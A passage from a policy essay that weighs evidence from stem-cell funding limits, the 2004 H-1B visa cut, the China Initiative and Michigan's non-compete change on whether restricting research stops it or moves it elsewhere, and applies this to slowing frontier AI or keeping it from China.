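Research can also move to a neighbouring subject. Furman and colleagues decided against using other stem-cell research as their main comparison because a scientist who lost funding for work on human embryos could easily switch to mouse embryos or adult cells. Similarly, if a funder refused to support research on cheaper training, a doctoral student in AI might study cheaper ways to run finished models, which would also make AI more widely available.

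### Engineers without visas

The number of H-1B visas available each year to most American companies fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, when a temporary increase expired. Glennon (2020), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, used confidential government surveys of 2,263 American multinationals from 1994 to 2014. After the cut, companies that had relied heavily on H-1B workers increased their foreign staff by 27 per cent more than companies that had not used the visas. They were also more likely to start doing research in a new country. Most of the growth was in Canada, India and China.

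Heavy users of the visas might have expanded abroad anyway, so Glennon also used two lotteries. In April 2007 and April 2008, companies sent in so many petitions within days that the government chose among them at random. Companies that lost more often were unlucky, which makes this very close to an experiment. The Congressional Research Service's *Measuring the Impacts of the H-1B Visa Program on Foreign Labor Markets* (2025) reports that, in the final version of the study, companies hired an average of 0.42 people abroad for every petition that lost.

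The formula can be applied to that number under three assumptions: each losing petition would have filled one American job, the company then left that job empty, and each person hired abroad did as much work as the missing employee would have. For 100 losing petitions, the companies' net reduction is then 100 − 42, or 58 jobs.

The worldwide reduction was probably smaller, because someone who was refused a visa could work for another company, and the first company could hire an American. Agostina Brinatti and Xing Guo, whose work the research service also summarises, studied the rise in H-1B refusals that began in 2017. They estimate that Canada received one extra application for permanent residence for every four American refusals. If those 25 people per 100 refusals were all in addition to Glennon's 42, the net reduction would be 33. The two groups probably overlap, because a company might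 hire in Canada the same person who was refused a visa in the United States, as Glennon told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

The assumption of equal work, by contrast, tends to understate the reduction. Glennon cites research suggesting that immigrants are often less inventive outside the United States. If each person hired abroad did only three-quarters as much work as one hired in the United States, to use a made-up figure, the 42 would count as about 32, and the net reduction would rise to 68.

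These data are old, cover only large American companies, and count jobs rather than discoveries. They are still the best evidence that an employer can keep someone's work going by moving the job, which an AI company with offices in London, Zurich or Toronto could easily do.

### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in late 2018 to investigate economic espionage and scientists' hidden ties to the Chinese state. According to the South China Morning Post, officials investigated at least 150 scientists and charged about two dozen. Several cases collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

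Far more scientists left the United States than prosecutors charged. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) traced scientists' moves through the affiliations listed on more than 200 million papers. AsAmNews' *Chinese scientists leaving the U.S. as many feel unwelcomed* (2023) reports that 900 scientists of Chinese descent who had begun their careers there left in 2010, and 2,621 in 2021. A brief from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre on China's economy, reports that departures rose by 75 per cent after the programme began and that two-thirds of those who left went to China.

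The weakness is that departures were already rising. China was building up its universities and offering good jobs, and the Covid-19 pandemic caused wide disruption from 2020. If the 75 per cent compares 2021 with 2018, about 1,500 people left in 2018, which means departures had been growing by 6 to 7 per cent a year. At that rate, about 1,800 people would have left in 2021. The actual figure was about 800 higher, which is a rough estimate of the extra departures that year, and the programme may not have caused all of them.

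Xie and colleagues also surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. SCCEI reports that 61 per cent had thought about leaving and 45 per cent were avoiding applying for federal grants. Ju Li, a co-author, told Physics World that avoiding grants was particularly common in engineering and computer science. Scientists who think about leaving may not leave, but those who avoid federal grants may do less research or do it for a company, and neither change would appear in the migration figures.

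*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues, 2024) is a later study with a better comparison group. It examined the National Institutes of Health's investigations of foreign ties, which also began in 2018. In a sample of more than 113,000 American scientists, it compared those who had worked with colleagues in China with those who had worked with colleagues in other countries. The scientists with Chinese partners became less productive relative to the others, especially on measures that gave more weight to influential papers. So the pressure seems to have prevented some research as well as moving some elsewhere.

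The United States once made the mistake of excluding a scientist who then did similar work for another country. In 1950, officials took away the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California whom they suspected of being a Communist. They kept him in the United States for five years, until his knowledge was out of date, and then let him go to China, where he led its missile programme.

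### Michigan's accidental experiment

Non-compete clauses keep people away from a rival without keeping them out of their field. Michigan had refused to enforce such clauses since 1905. In March 1985 the legislature repealed the old law as part of a general antitrust reform, apparently without noticing that this made non-competes enforceable. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, found no mention of non-competes in more than twenty pages of legislative analysis, and one Michigan lawyer told them the change came "out of the blue".

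The accident is useful because employers had not lobbied for the change and inventors had not prepared for it. Marx and colleagues used several decades of patents to track inventors' moves between employers, and compared Michigan with states that continued to refuse enforcement. Michigan's inventors became less likely to change jobs. In the final version of the study, published in 2009, the estimated relative fall was about 8 per cent.

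The effect was larger for inventors with narrow specialities. A general programmer can leave for a company in a different industry, but a speech-recognition scientist will mostly get offers from competitors, which the clause bars her from joining. Many frontier AI engineers are in the same position.

Patent data miss engineers who never patent, and they show a move only when the inventor patents again. The study also doesn't measure how much research Michigan lost. Inventors who stay keep inventing for their old employer, so total research may hardly change even though rivals get less help. Some inventors did leave the state. A follow-up, *Regional disadvantage?* (Singh, Fleming and Marx, 2018), attributed a brain drain from Michigan to enforcement, and CBS News reports that enforcement drove away the most productive and collaborative inventors.

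### Did laws work better than money?

Stem-cell research allows a rough comparison, because some countries did more than limit public funding. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, as constrained. Most of them made at least some research on human embryonic stem cells illegal. Together, the ten countries contributed 11 per cent of the world's papers on these cells, but 25 per cent of those on RNA interference and 28 per cent of those on other stem cells over about the same years. The United States, which limited only federal funding, had no such gap.

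Within a country, legal limits seem to have suppressed the work much more than funding limits did. A Harvard scientist could get around the funding rule by finding a rich donor, but a donor could not exempt a German scientist from criminal law. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the economists also counted cultural norms as constraints. Countries that ban embryo research tend to have many people who object to it, so fewer of their scientists might have chosen the field even without a ban.

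It is much harder to say whether the laws reduced the world's total research. Thirty-four countries with looser rules contributed 54 per cent of embryonic stem-cell papers, compared with 37 per cent of those on RNA interference. That gap could reflect displacement, but everyone else's share would also have risen if German scientists had given up and nobody had replaced them. There is some evidence of replacement. Researchers in China, India and Brazil told an interviewer that they saw an opportunity in this area of medicine because countries such as the United States were holding back.

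The American funding limit therefore reduced the work for a few years and had a longer effect on who did it and in which state. The visa cuts mainly changed where people worked, since they often stayed with the same multinational. Non-compete clauses changed whom people worked for. The China Initiative probably led some scientists to move abroad, discouraged others from applying for federal grants and reduced the output of some who stayed.

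### Where AI researchers have gone

Chinese AI researchers in the United States have so far moved less than the figures for Chinese-born scientists in general might suggest. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions. These researchers had established careers, so the count misses students who decided not to come. It also ends before the June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models.

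China can also train its own researchers. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution, traces the careers of about 200 researchers who had worked on DeepSeek's papers. It reports that more than half had never studied or worked outside China, and that about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Keeping Chinese researchers out of American laboratories could have affected only a minority of the people who built DeepSeek's models, and might have brought some of them home sooner.

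Individual moves show how quickly researchers can resume work elsewhere. Shunyu Yao, who worked on AI agents at OpenAI, became chief scientist at the Chinese company Tencent in 2025. OpenAI opened its Zurich office by hiring three researchers from Google DeepMind, and Meta hired them about half a year later. When American officials denied Kai Chen, a Canadian researcher at OpenAI, a green card in 2025, Chen planned to keep working for the company from Vancouver.

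### Would AI work restart faster?

In most respects AI research should move elsewhere more easily than stem-cell research. Harvard needed years to raise its $50 million and set up separate laboratories, while investors put $122 billion into OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026. A public funder that refused the doctoral student's project might delay her by only a few weeks, because AI companies are already looking for people like her. She could also take her work with her more easily than a biologist, who needs cells, equipment and a licensed building.

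AI agents make displacement even easier. If the engineer's old employer gives her tasks to agents, the "work stopped" term in the formula may be close to zero before she finds a new job. This did not arise in the studies, because no laboratory in 2001 or 2007 could replace a scientist with software.

Compute is the main reason displacement might be lower. The engineer can't take a data centre with her when she moves to another country. If her new employer has too few advanced chips, she can't run the experiments she ran in San Francisco, and she might get half as much done. The difference is greater for frontier training runs, which very few places could host. A limit on large runs would therefore be harder to escape than a bar on people, if the owners of the other large data centres accepted it too.

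Every study here concerns restrictions that some countries or states imposed and others did not. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty is meant to keep the work from restarting anywhere, and the evidence from Michigan or the H-1B lottery cannot show whether that would succeed. The stem-cell figures suggest that the treaty would need very wide membership, because scientists had 34 countries with looser rules to choose from. For frontier AI, the few countries with enough chips might matter more than all the others combined.

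### Slowing AI or keeping it from China

The same displacement can count as a success or a failure, depending on the aim. Suppose the United States excludes 100 foreign engineers and nobody replaces them. Suppose also that 40 move to Canadian AI companies, 20 join Chinese ones and 40 leave the field.

Somebody who wants to slow all AI research would count a net reduction of 40 engineers. Even a temporary reduction, like the fall in American stem-cell research, could be worthwhile because it would give safety researchers more time. But if Andrea Miotti is right that one superintelligent system could kill everyone, a 40 per cent reduction only postpones the danger unless the remaining 60 engineers are also stopped or somebody works out how to control such a system in the meantime.

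A security official who wants to keep AI from China would ignore the 40 engineers in Canada, at least while Canada remained an ally. The official would ask whether the 20 who joined Chinese companies help China more than all 100 would have by leaking secrets from American companies. The China Initiative looks poor by this standard. If two-thirds of the roughly 800 extra scientists who left in 2021 went to China, the country gained more than 500 American-trained scientists in one year, while the whole programme led to charges against about two dozen scientists.

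Excluding a few risky people from access to a model's weights may be worthwhile even if some of them later move to China, because one thief with a copy of the weights could give a rival more help than 20 honest engineers would in a year. Those excluded also have less reason to move if they keep their jobs and work on something less sensitive.
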